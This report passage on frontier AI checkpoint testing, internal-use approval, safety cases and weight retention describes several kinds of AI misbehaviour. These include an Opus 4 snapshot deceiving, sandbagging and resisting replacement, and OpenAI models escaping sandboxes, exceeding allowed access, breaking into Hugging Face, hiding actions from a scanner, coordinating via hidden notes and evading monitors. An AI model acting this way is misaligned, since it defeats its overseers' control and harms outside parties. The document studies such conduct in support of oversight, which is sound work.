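An early snapshot of Opus 4 is the best-documented case of a flaw in one checkpoint. Before the model's release in May 2025, Anthropic asked Apollo Research, an outside organisation that studies deception by AI models, to test the snapshot for sabotage. Apollo reported that it engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model the group had studied. The snapshot tried to write self-spreading malware, fabricated legal documents, and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. It could also deliberately score badly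 when it found that a good result would lead to its withdrawal. Apollo doubted that these attempts would have worked in practice, but because of the rate of scheming, it advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

Anthropic largely agreed with the findings, which matched its own observations. It attributed them mostly to the snapshot being far too willing to follow harmful system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before a conversation). Early versions readily planned terrorist attacks when prompted. This was partly because Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It restored the dataset, made several other rounds of changes, and judged the final model about as cautious as earlier models.

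Anthropic also had reservations about the tests. Most of Apollo's scenarios told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and the fictional companies had names like "SocialMedia Co.". None of the scenarios used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant. Such tests are better evidence of what a model can be pushed into doing than of how often it would do it in normal use. Still, Anthropic called the increase over Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

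The weak point is that Anthropic has no results from the same tests for the final model. It believes the final version behaves roughly like its other released models, based on similar scenarios in its own automated audits. That is some evidence, but it comes from the developer and from different tests. A contributor to the online discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* found it strange that the company had not hired Apollo again for the final model, but stressed that developers who admit no risks at all are far worse.

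Changes made late in training do not always fix a problem. If the final Opus 4 believes it has already begun copying itself out of Anthropic's servers, it will generally still continue, because ordinary training did little to penalise this behaviour and Anthropic added measures against it only very late. Anthropic relied on its security to prevent an actual escape, and released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution.

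### Which version each test used

Several important tests in the Opus 4 report used versions other than the released model, although the released model is the default and readers of safety reports tend to assume that every result describes it. The table also includes two cases from outside that report. One is OpenAI's deep research, a system that writes long reports from web sources, which METR mentions. The other is the testing of Claude Mythos Preview by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), discussed later in this section.

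| Test | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Opus 4: weapons, cyber and autonomy | Several snapshots with safety training, several helpful-only snapshots, and the release candidates |
| Opus 4: refusing harmful requests | Final model, with and without extra filters |
| Opus 4: obeying harmful system prompts | Many snapshots, then the final model after the fixes |
| Opus 4: interviews about its goals | Early snapshots and the final model |
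| Opus 4: Apollo's tests for sabotage and deception | One early snapshot only |
| OpenAI's deep research: help with biological threats | Versions without safety measures |
| Mythos Preview: simulated network attacks | One checkpoint before release, and a newer one afterwards |

The Opus 4 rows show that Anthropic tested many versions of the model to find out what it could do, and compared early and final versions to see whether a fix had worked. Only the outside test has no final-model result for comparison. In interviews, early snapshots claimed goals that included planting backdoors and ending human civilisation, while the final model usually named harmless ones, such as being a helpful assistant.

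Anthropic has published shorter reports for smaller updates. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025), for Claude Opus 4.1, appeared three months after Opus 4. It has sections on harmful requests, bias, prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that a model reads), reward hacking and the policy's capability tests. The alignment section has headings for an automated audit, tests of misbehaviour by agents and an update on model welfare, but none for outside scenarios like Apollo's.

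In February 2026, citing its reports on Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It said that doing so required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore promised a separate sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeds Opus 4.5. Quick tests on intermediate checkpoints can establish less when even the release version needs that much judgment.

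### Three successes in ten, then six

The tests of Mythos Preview show how hard it is to compare two checkpoints of the same model. AISI built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. The network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

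AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May, concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change the institute's estimates of what frontier models can do.

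Twice as many successes looks like a clear improvement. With so few runs, however, chance alone often produces such a gap. Fisher's exact test measures how often. Suppose the two checkpoints are equally good, and nine of the 20 runs happen to succeed. There are 167,960 ways to choose which nine. In 25,200 of them, three successes fall to the older checkpoint and six to the newer. More lopsided splits in the same direction add 5,400, 450 and 10 ways. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction as well gives

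$$p = \frac{2 \times (25{,}200 + 5{,}400 + 450 + 10)}{167{,}960} \approx 0.37$$

In 37% of such cases, two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 successes in 10 attempts. Researchers usually want less than 5% before they call a difference significant. With the older checkpoint at 3 successes, the newer one would have needed 9 to meet that threshold (p ≈ 0.02), since 8 gives p ≈ 0.07. Each result is also imprecise on its own. Three in ten is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with one from 26% to 88%.

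None of this means that the model did not improve, because ten runs would probably have missed a real improvement. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an experiment of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in eight. The same proportions become more convincing with more runs:

| Runs per checkpoint | Successes | p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 and 6 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 6 and 12 | 0.11 |
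| 30 | 9 and 18 | 0.04 |

An evaluator cannot count on seeing exactly these proportions, so planning needs a margin. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from success rate $p_1$ to $p_2$, with $\bar p$ as their average, the standard formula for the number of runs per checkpoint is

$$n \approx \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

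Detecting a rise in success rate from 30% to 60% between two checkpoints takes 42 runs per checkpoint, or about 49 with Fisher's stricter test. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run, so the 98 runs for both checkpoints could use 9.8 billion tokens. Detecting a smaller rise, from 30% to 40%, takes more than 350 runs per checkpoint.

Evaluators can learn more from the same runs by counting the steps completed in each one, rather than recording only whether the model finished, because a run that stops at step 31 then counts for more than one that stops at step 5. Results from other tests also help. The older checkpoint never completed AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, while the newer one did so in 3 of 10 attempts. If the older one also had ten attempts, the difference gives p ≈ 0.21, and a rough pooling of both simulations gives 0.08. Together with AISI's statement that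 the newer checkpoint had stronger cyber results, this makes a real improvement more likely than not, though its size is uncertain.

Many safety decisions depend more on whether a checkpoint has a dangerous ability than on how it compares with an earlier one. One complete attack on Cooling Tower shows that the newer checkpoint can carry it out, and more runs would only refine the estimate of its success rate. Showing that it cannot is much harder. A model that succeeds one time in four will fail ten times in a row about 6% of the time, so ten failures do not rule out a dangerous ability.

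### Carrying results over to another checkpoint

A developer that cannot test every checkpoint has to apply some results to versions that nobody tested. Outside audits of AI companies have a related problem. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditors reached it can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when those no longer hold. For a test on a checkpoint, the assumptions would include the exact weights, the safety training, the filters around the model, and the tools and number of tokens it could use.

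Even without further training, a test result can come to understate what a model can do if users give it better tools or a larger budget. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens and expected it to do better with more.

The checkpoints from the earlier example show how the rules might work. The table assumes the developer has thoroughly tested K88-A, the post-trained model, and K88-W, the weights before post-training. The rules are inferences from the evidence above and do not come from any company's policy.

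| Checkpoint | Results on dangerous abilities | Results on refusals and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| K88, same weights with optimizer state | Carry over from K88-W in full | Carry over in full |
| Day 60 of the same run | K88-W's results serve as a ceiling | Do not carry over |
| K88-A4, compressed to 4 bits | K88-A's results serve as a rough ceiling, with a short check | Need a new test |
| K88-A behind stricter filters | Carry over for the model itself | Need a new test of the whole system |
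| K88-A with refusals trained away | Need a new test wherever K88-A refused | Need a new test |
| K88-A after another month of reinforcement learning | Dangerous findings stand, reassuring ones lapse | Need a new test |

In the last row, evidence that a checkpoint has a dangerous capability applies to later checkpoints more reliably than evidence that it lacks one. If K88-A can carry out a network attack, its descendants probably can too, and the developer should assume so until a test shows otherwise. If K88-A failed, another month of training could change that. Filters are simpler because they don't change the weights. According to Anthropic, the share of harmless responses to clearly harmful requests rose from 98.43% to 98.76% with the extra filters for Opus 4 switched on, and the filters blocked every harmful response to the biology prompts.

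A short check needs enough attempts to rule out a meaningful improvement. To show that a new checkpoint is at most 10 percentage points better than the tested one, at a success rate of about 50%, a developer needs about 310 attempts with each. For 5 points, the number is about 1,240. Both figures assume that the two checkpoints are equally good and that the developer wants an 80% chance of a clear answer. A developer can run that many attempts on a bank of automated questions, but not on a 32-step attack that uses millions of tokens. The questions also have to be hard enough to show an improvement. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's set of shorter cyber tests on every attempt, so a stronger checkpoint would get the same score on them.

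Some developers extend the idea beyond their own models. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, first compares its models with others on benchmarks related to a dangerous ability. If its model scores lower than another organisation's model that evaluators have found to be definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes that its own is below it too, according to the company's framework, which METR quotes. This is sensible for a weaker general-purpose model but riskier for a checkpoint with special training in one field, since general benchmarks might not measure the skill that matters.

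## Approving a checkpoint for use inside the company

After testing what a checkpoint can do, a developer still has to decide whether its own staff may use it, often months before a release and sometimes for a model that is never released. A release date forces a decision, but internal use can spread from one researcher to the whole company within weeks without anyone setting a time to check. In 2026 OpenAI reported three incidents in which models went beyond their limits: one during limited use by staff, one during a test, and one in the middle of training.

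### Why companies use models before releasing them

The newest model is usually the most useful one for building the next. Much of that work is programming. According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, Claude wrote over 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026, and OpenAI had raised the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure separates released models from unreleased ones. Companies also use new models for research. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane.

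Models also supervise other models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a report on research priorities with more than 100 contributors, warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, even in safety evaluations, and that people may struggle to verify that oversight. Other internal models, including some in Anthropic's February inventory, produce training data. Their faults can pass to successors trained on that data, so a checkpoint that customers never use may still affect the product they get.

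Transformer describes two kinds of harm. An employee with access to a helpful-only model could use it for an attack, or a model could quietly sabotage research by altering numbers or burying inconvenient results. A model might do this simply because it pursues its task too hard. Such sabotage is hard to tell from ordinary error because nobody knows the answer to a research question in advance. Harm can also reach people outside the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares this to a new aircraft that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't passengers.

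### How internal checks differ from release checks

Before a release, testers focus on misuse by outside users, so they check whether the model refuses harmful requests and whether the filters around it work. Inside the company the users are fewer and known, but the model often has fewer restrictions and can access code, research clusters and colleagues' files. Even a perfect refusal score is weak evidence that an agent will stay on task while working on a cluster for two days.

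The three leading developers' published rules start to apply at different points.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | Staff already use the model, and it poses significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports | A published analysis, within 30 days of deciding that the model qualifies |
| OpenAI, framework of April 2025 | Large-scale internal use of a model rated High in cybersecurity | Safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour |
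| OpenAI, for Astra | Before wider internal use | An alignment evaluation |
| Google DeepMind, framework version 3.0 | Large-scale internal use of a model that reaches a threshold for automating AI research | A reviewed safety case, meaning a written argument that the use is safe enough |

Google DeepMind's rule dates from September 2025, before version 3.1, so the wording may have changed. The Astra rule is the firmest of the four, since OpenAI describes it as "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment". OpenAI says its separate governance framework covers internal models only for the risk that a model gets around oversight.

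Anthropic's analysis can come after the work has begun. The other rules are limited by words such as "large-scale" and "broader", so they don't cover the weeks when a few researchers try a new model. All three OpenAI incidents happened in those weeks or earlier. The safety review that OpenAI now requires after isolated training would cover some of that period.

### The model that OpenAI paused and then restored

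The model behind the Erdős result could work alone for very long periods, and a limited group of staff was using it under monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, reports failures that the company's evaluations before internal use had missed. These failures arose because many safeguards checked one action at a time, while this model could take thousands of actions towards one goal. OpenAI does not mention switching off any safeguard.

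In one case the model found a real improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead spent an hour finding a way around the restrictions of its sandbox (an isolated virtual computer), where earlier models had given up, and submitted its result on the public site GitHub, following the contest's instructions. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record submissions cite it. Some of OpenAI's research therefore leaked without any weights leaving the company, which a cap on stolen weights could not have prevented.

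In another case the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised what it was doing from a security scanner. Each step could look acceptable by itself. OpenAI credits limited, monitored use with bringing such cases to light. It paused access and then made several changes:

- It turned the observed failures into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions in long sessions, which the model had been worse at than in short ones.
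- It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked.
- It gave users a better view of what a session had done.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of them than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged all the misses low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model could reach on a machine if it had not timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Some security teams would rate those two misses as more severe. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks.

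The replay is weak evidence, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same failures, and it concedes that a replayed model does not always misbehave in the same way. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi praises the company for pausing the model and describing the problems in detail. But he doubts that better controls fix the underlying problem, which is that the model will get around restrictions when that helps it finish a task. Transformer also estimates that outsiders did not learn of the GitHub incident until at least ten weeks after it happened.

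### The models that broke into Hugging Face

On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first described the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sells to customers, and a more capable "pre-release model". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) later described the second as an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release. That model drove most of the attack. It was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun reinforcement learning in May or June, and had been trained in persistence and in working with other agents. Only a small number of staff used it, and a pre-release review would never have covered it.

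OpenAI was testing the models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. It had deliberately left off the filters that block hacking requests, since they would hide what the models could do. The models also ran without the standing instructions, surrounding software and automatic reviewer of risky actions that OpenAI uses with customers. The monitors that read a model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) did not cover these tests either. OpenAI could have used them and still measured the models' full ability, because a monitor that only reads and raises alarms doesn't lower a test score. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face.

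OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox beforehand but describes no comparable approval of the model. The agents escaped by exploiting unknown flaws in software the sandbox depended on, and they entered other companies' systems partly with login credentials left exposed online. By then, agents working on separate tasks had been leaving each other notes on a shared server for weeks, against OpenAI's intentions.

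Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the shared notes, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
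| June 27 | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents scanning the research network | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After the shared server failed, responders found that someone had taken it over | Rebuilt the server, and resumed cyber tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual use of credentials | Stopped the test, and linked it to Hugging Face on July 20 |

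Nearly eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. The June alert is the most instructive because the responders correctly traced the activity to the test but let it run.

Impossible tasks played a large part. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their shared notes. The ratio of the two rates is

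$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47$$

so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents that could not succeed by the intended route kept looking for others, and the more reasoning OpenAI allowed them, the more often they joined in.

The containment effort showed why a complete checkpoint register matters. By July 23 OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on this family of models and locked the weights, but on July 29 it shut down one more checkpoint from the family, which had seen little use. The earlier agents had also left material behind. On July 19 agents running on a different internal model, from the Astra family, found it and used it to regain administrator access. Even a well-behaved checkpoint can therefore obtain the means of an attack from material left by earlier ones.

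OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, the rule covers all tool use. Staff who receive the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also promises alignment measurements for "intermediate or experimental checkpoints used only for internal research, training, or evaluation", and clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

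### The training run of September 20

The third model was still in reinforcement learning, practising web searches, and was supposed to reach only an offline copy of the web. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* quotes OpenAI's report, which mentions no safeguard that the company had switched off. The run had a safety case, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt.

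The agent found a gap in the network filtering and used it to query a public chatbot. Monitoring raised an alert, and a human reviewer acknowledged it. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI then added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented the access. It paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again in tests. It also decided not to resume training this model, although further training might well have removed the habit, since "the existing reward signal already correctly penalised this behaviour".

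The damage was trivial compared with July's, but the case matters because the model acted on an outside system before there was a finished checkpoint to review. Approval normally covers a fixed set of weights that testers examine before staff use it. During reinforcement learning, the weights change at every step, and each version acts through tools before anyone has tested it. With hourly saves, as in the earlier 90-day example, even a company that tested every saved checkpoint would miss the versions between saves. The first approval therefore has to cover the training run and its surroundings.

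A similar event happened in May. According to OpenAI, an agent in a training run used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a file it needed. The September agent got out even though OpenAI had already tightened its controls and written down why they should hold.

### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. The idea of applying them to training also predates the events of 2026. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (including training and fine-tuning) as well as to deploy. The same year, Anthropic wrote that a safety case should ideally put a limit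 on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a system, and that a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages.

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that a written safety case should come before a frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. This would replace a single decision at the start with a series of decisions, each based on how the model has behaved so far.

A small calculation shows what such a document has to establish. Let $a$ be the chance that the model gets out of its environment during the run, $d$ the chance that monitoring misses it, and $r$ the chance that staff see the alert but don't stop the run in time. The chance of an escape that continues unchecked is

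$$P = a\,\bigl(d + (1-d)\,r\bigr)$$

With invented values of 5% for $a$, 5% for $d$ and 10% for $r$, $P$ is 0.7%. If a gap in the network makes escape nearly certain, $a$ rises to about 100% and $P$ to about 14.5%, twenty times as much. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on isolation. In September isolation failed, monitoring worked, and the response was slow, so the values of $a$ and $r$ were too optimistic for that run.

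A useful safety case would list each assumption, the test that supports it, the date of that test, and what happens if the assumption fails. For example, a drill could test the assumption that the run stops automatically after a severe alert. Still, a developer that badly wants to continue a run can write a persuasive case for it. A reviewer from outside the training team, with the power to refuse approval, would help more than a longer document.

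### What an approval should contain

No company appears to have published a complete form for approving internal use. The procedure below is inferred from the incidents and from principles that Bengio and colleagues set out for AI agents, including least privilege (no more access than the task needs), validated deployment, interruptibility and human oversight. It uses the earlier example of K88-A4, the compressed model that the operations team prepared for staff. The deadlines and group sizes are invented.

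| Item | Entry for K88-A4 |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Fixing errors in the evaluation software, for a team of 30, with one responsible person |
| Tools | Read and change one code collection, run its tests |
| Network | An isolated machine with no internet, and no storage shared with other agents |
| Tests required | A short capability check against K88-A, new tests of refusals and behaviour, and long sessions that include impossible tasks |
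| Monitoring | A monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause them |
| Stopping | Any on-call responder may stop it, and it stops by itself if nobody answers an alert within 30 minutes |
| Restarting | The responsible person and a reviewer from another team must agree |
| Expiry | After 60 days, or as soon as the weights, tools, instructions or purpose change |

Approval has to cover the whole setup because the same weights can behave very differently in another one. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT customers, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. If a researcher moves K88-A4 to a bare test environment, the earlier approval is little evidence of how the model will behave there. A stated purpose also helps the monitor, since a model approved to repair evaluation software shouldn't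 be looking for colleagues' credentials.

The impossible tasks test whether the agent stops and asks when it cannot succeed, as OpenAI now trains its models to do. The ban on shared storage removes the place where the July agents left their notes.

Access can then widen in steps. Suppose the 30-member team runs $n$ sessions and sees no serious misbehaviour. If the sessions are independent, the true rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

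$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 sessions without a serious incident, the incident rate could still be 1%, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1%. If the company opened the model to all staff for 10,000 sessions a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean ten serious incidents a day. A trial without incidents can justify a limited expansion of access, but it cannot replace monitoring. These estimates also assume that somebody would have noticed each incident and that later sessions resemble the early ones. The second assumption fails if someone lets the model work for three days instead of three hours, so the approval should state a maximum session length.

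Training runs can use the same form with a few changes. The purpose is the training itself, the tools and network entries describe the practice environments, and the expiry is the next point at which the company decides whether to continue. The safety case supplies the reasons for those entries. Staff who want to use a checkpoint from the run still need a separate approval, because they will give it different tasks and tools.

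### The objection that approval slows research

Researchers try new checkpoints every day, and a week's wait for approval could be a greater burden than the experiment itself. OpenAI, for example, reported that its 2026 controls caused delays and required extra computing. Competition makes this worse, because a company's programmers have to use a weaker model while its best one is held for review. Transformer quoted an OpenAI employee known online as Roon, who acknowledged that taking down the long-running model came "at expense to internal acceleration", although he thought it boded well for safety.

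False alarms add to the staff time that monitoring takes. A company might run 10,000 agent sessions a day, five of which go out of bounds, with a monitor that catches four of those five. If the monitor also flags 0.2% of the harmless sessions, it raises about 20 false alarms, and only one alert in six is real. At half an hour each, the 24 alerts take 12 hours of staff time a day, which a company of this size can manage. If it flagged 2% of the harmless sessions, there would be about 200 false alarms a day, and responders would soon learn to ignore the alerts. OpenAI made the first version of its session monitor deliberately conservative and has since been tuning it to interrupt less.

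OpenAI answers the objection by saying that safety "is what allows progress to go further". A company that has just stopped its training has an obvious interest in that view, but its experience in 2026 gives the claim some support. After the July incident it shut down a whole family of models, rebuilt infrastructure and reviewed its paused work item by item to decide what could resume. In September it gave up a model partway through training and paused work on all its most capable ones. No published figures compare these losses with the burden of earlier checks, so it is unclear which is larger in an ordinary year. In the July case, though, the missing step would have taken little effort, because OpenAI already had monitors and had not switched them on for the test.

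Approval can also be lighter for some work than for other work. OpenAI says its newer monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute to inspect a model's internal activity at every token, and passes only suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more. Approval can follow the same pattern. A lab could give a single approval for using all checkpoints from the first weeks of a run in experiments without tools, since these checkpoints are weak and can't act on anything. It could keep individual review for late checkpoints, models with extra training in hacking, and any agent that can run code near other systems. Researchers would then wait longest for the combination of model and access that caused the trouble in July.

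## Keeping and deleting checkpoints

When an approval for internal use expires, staff lose permission to run the checkpoint, but its files stay on disk. Somebody then has to decide whether to keep or delete them. This is fairly simple for released models, because there are few of them and each has a product team. An ordinary training run leaves hundreds of intermediate checkpoints. Nobody will load most of them again, but the developer can't be sure in advance which ones it will need.

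### Reasons to keep a checkpoint

The most common reason to keep checkpoints is recovery. Restarting a crashed run requires only the newest good checkpoint, so an hourly checkpoint loses most of its value within a day. Engineers need older checkpoints for faults they notice only days later, such as poisoned data.

A late checkpoint can also be the starting point for the next model. A developer that deleted K88 and its weights-only copy after one round of post-training would have to repeat 88 days of training to try a different recipe.

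Researchers who study how abilities develop need checkpoints from many points in a training run. Safety teams need them to find when a model crossed a capability threshold. The seven-test search described earlier works only if the daily checkpoints still exist. Stored checkpoints also let testers run tests devised after training.

After an incident, investigators want the weights of the model that misbehaved. OpenAI needed the long-running model from its July 2026 report to test its new monitor on replays of past situations. After the Hugging Face attack, it locked the weights of the models involved, which prevents their use but keeps them as evidence. During reinforcement learning the weights change at every step, so the checkpoint saved closest to the incident may be the best evidence available. A clean-up job that keeps only the ten newest hourly checkpoints would delete it within ten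 hours. A serious alert should therefore suspend automatic deletion for that run.

A company that expects a lawsuit or an official investigation issues a legal hold, telling staff to keep any relevant checkpoints and other records, whatever the normal deletion schedule. Some laws also require companies to keep certain records.

The least certain reason to keep checkpoints is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally. If they do, erasing the last copy of a model could wrong it. No accepted test can settle whether they do. The idea is also hard to apply to a training run, because nobody knows whether nearly identical checkpoints, such as those from days 87 and 88, would count as one model or two. But the argument concerns only the last copy, so it isn't a reason to keep duplicates.

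### Reasons to delete one

Storage cost is a weaker reason to delete checkpoints than it seems. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, the 200 copies in the running example cost about $600,000 a year. Keeping one copy of each of the 2,160 hourly saves would cost about $6.5 million a year. Both sums are small compared with a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars, although a developer with many runs pays for storage on each one.

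Theft is the stronger reason, but the number of copies is a poor measure of the risk. A thief needs only one late checkpoint, and somebody who breaks into a storage system can probably reach everything in it. Suppose each place that holds a late checkpoint has a 2% chance a year of a successful theft, independently of the others. With $k$ places the chance of at least one theft is

$$1 - 0.98^k$$

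or 9.6% for five places and 4.0% for two. Deleting the other 89 daily checkpoints from a building that still holds K88 hardly changes this. It does make it affordable to protect what remains, because a company that could never fit 2.5 petabytes into its most secure storage may easily find room for 30 terabytes.

The risk also falls with age, as downloadable models catch up. Deleting a checkpoint promptly therefore removes far more risk than deleting it after three years. Models specially trained in hacking or biology are an exception, because public models that overtake them in general ability may still lack those skills.

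Finally, companies lose track of their checkpoints. If a fifth of the staff leave every year, 36% of the checkpoints will have lost their original owner after two years (1 − 0.8²). Whoever inherits the storage sees a large folder with a cryptic name and has good reason to leave it alone. This is how checkpoints come to be forgotten on a disk, as RAND describes.

### What developers have promised

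No developer appears to publish a retention period for intermediate checkpoints. Anthropic came closest in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), where it promised to preserve the weights of all publicly released models, and of all models "deployed for significant internal use" from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

The commitment does not mention intermediate checkpoints. One would qualify only if staff made "significant" use of it, a term Anthropic does not define. In the running example, K88-A would qualify once the company released it, and K88-A4 would if enough staff worked with it. K88, the model both descend from, would not qualify. The commitment covers only weights, so Anthropic could delete the optimizer state of every model it keeps. The commitment is a minimum, and Anthropic may well keep much more.

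Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping the weights of old models. Some users are attached to particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and models might have morally relevant preferences about their replacement. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being taken offline and replaced, and resorted to harmful means when it had no ethical ones left. A model that expects its weights to survive may have less reason to resist replacement.

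That last argument also applies to checkpoints the commitment does not cover. Checkpoints in testing are the most likely to face the prospect of withdrawal, and the early Opus 4 snapshot that Apollo Research examined could deliberately score badly to avoid it. Yet the commitment does not apply if a company drops a checkpoint because of its test results, before anyone has used it much. Extending the commitment to every tested checkpoint would be cheap. At the price assumed above, storing one copy of the weights of a model as large as Mistral Large 4 costs about $500 a year, though a second copy and strict security would add to that.

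Preserving a model does not keep it available to the public. Anthropic still retires models because the cost of serving them rises roughly in proportion to their number. It interviews each model before retirement and records its preferences, without promising to act on them. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, called the measures "steps beyond anything I’ve seen at other AI labs" and asked for practical ways to keep old models accessible.

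Keeping weights for the life of the company means having to protect them for just as long. The commitment also leaves open what happens to them if Anthropic closes or another company buys it.

ByteDance's practice goes further in one respect, since its engineers write that all checkpoint files must be kept for traceability. They give no time limit, and a description in an engineering paper does not bind the company.

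### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

A decision not to release a model leaves largely open whether its weights will be kept or deleted. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met its safety and alignment standards. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects, such as laziness, but fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on telling users what it had done, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

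24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*, a Bulgarian newspaper's summary of reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI plans to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. This is second-hand, but the plan makes technical sense. The faults that Jain named concern behaviour, which post-training largely shapes, so a new round of post-training from the same base might avoid them without the expense of another pretraining run. But if pretraining contributed to the faults, every model built on that base could inherit them, so each one needs the tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

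OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. Astra could be one of the models OpenAI had in mind, but the September reports don't name a successor.

Press reports leave open whether OpenAI's staff still use the finished GPT-6.1 Astra, which is a separate question from whether its base is reused. Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but that those it ships to users face "an extremely high bar". So a model can fail the release standard and still meet the internal one. Either way, there are good reasons to keep the failed version, since engineers can compare its successors with it and check whether a new monitor catches its known faults. For storage purposes, it is now an intermediate checkpoint, and an especially attractive one to steal because outsiders can't get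 it any other way.

### A schedule for 200 copies

The deadlines in this illustration are invented. They run from the point when the team has finished post-training K88. The register then lists 200 copies. Of these, 180 are daily checkpoints (two copies of each of 90), and 16 are recovery saves from the run's final hours (two copies of each of eight). The other four are K88-W, the two copies of K88-A, and K88-A4. The 200 copies are held in five places: the training cluster, the second building, the research cluster, the serving cluster and the outside tester.

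| Time | What changes | Copies left | Places | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Nothing yet | 200 | 5 | 2,476 TB |
| 1 week | The 16 recovery copies expire | 184 | 5 | 2,275 TB |
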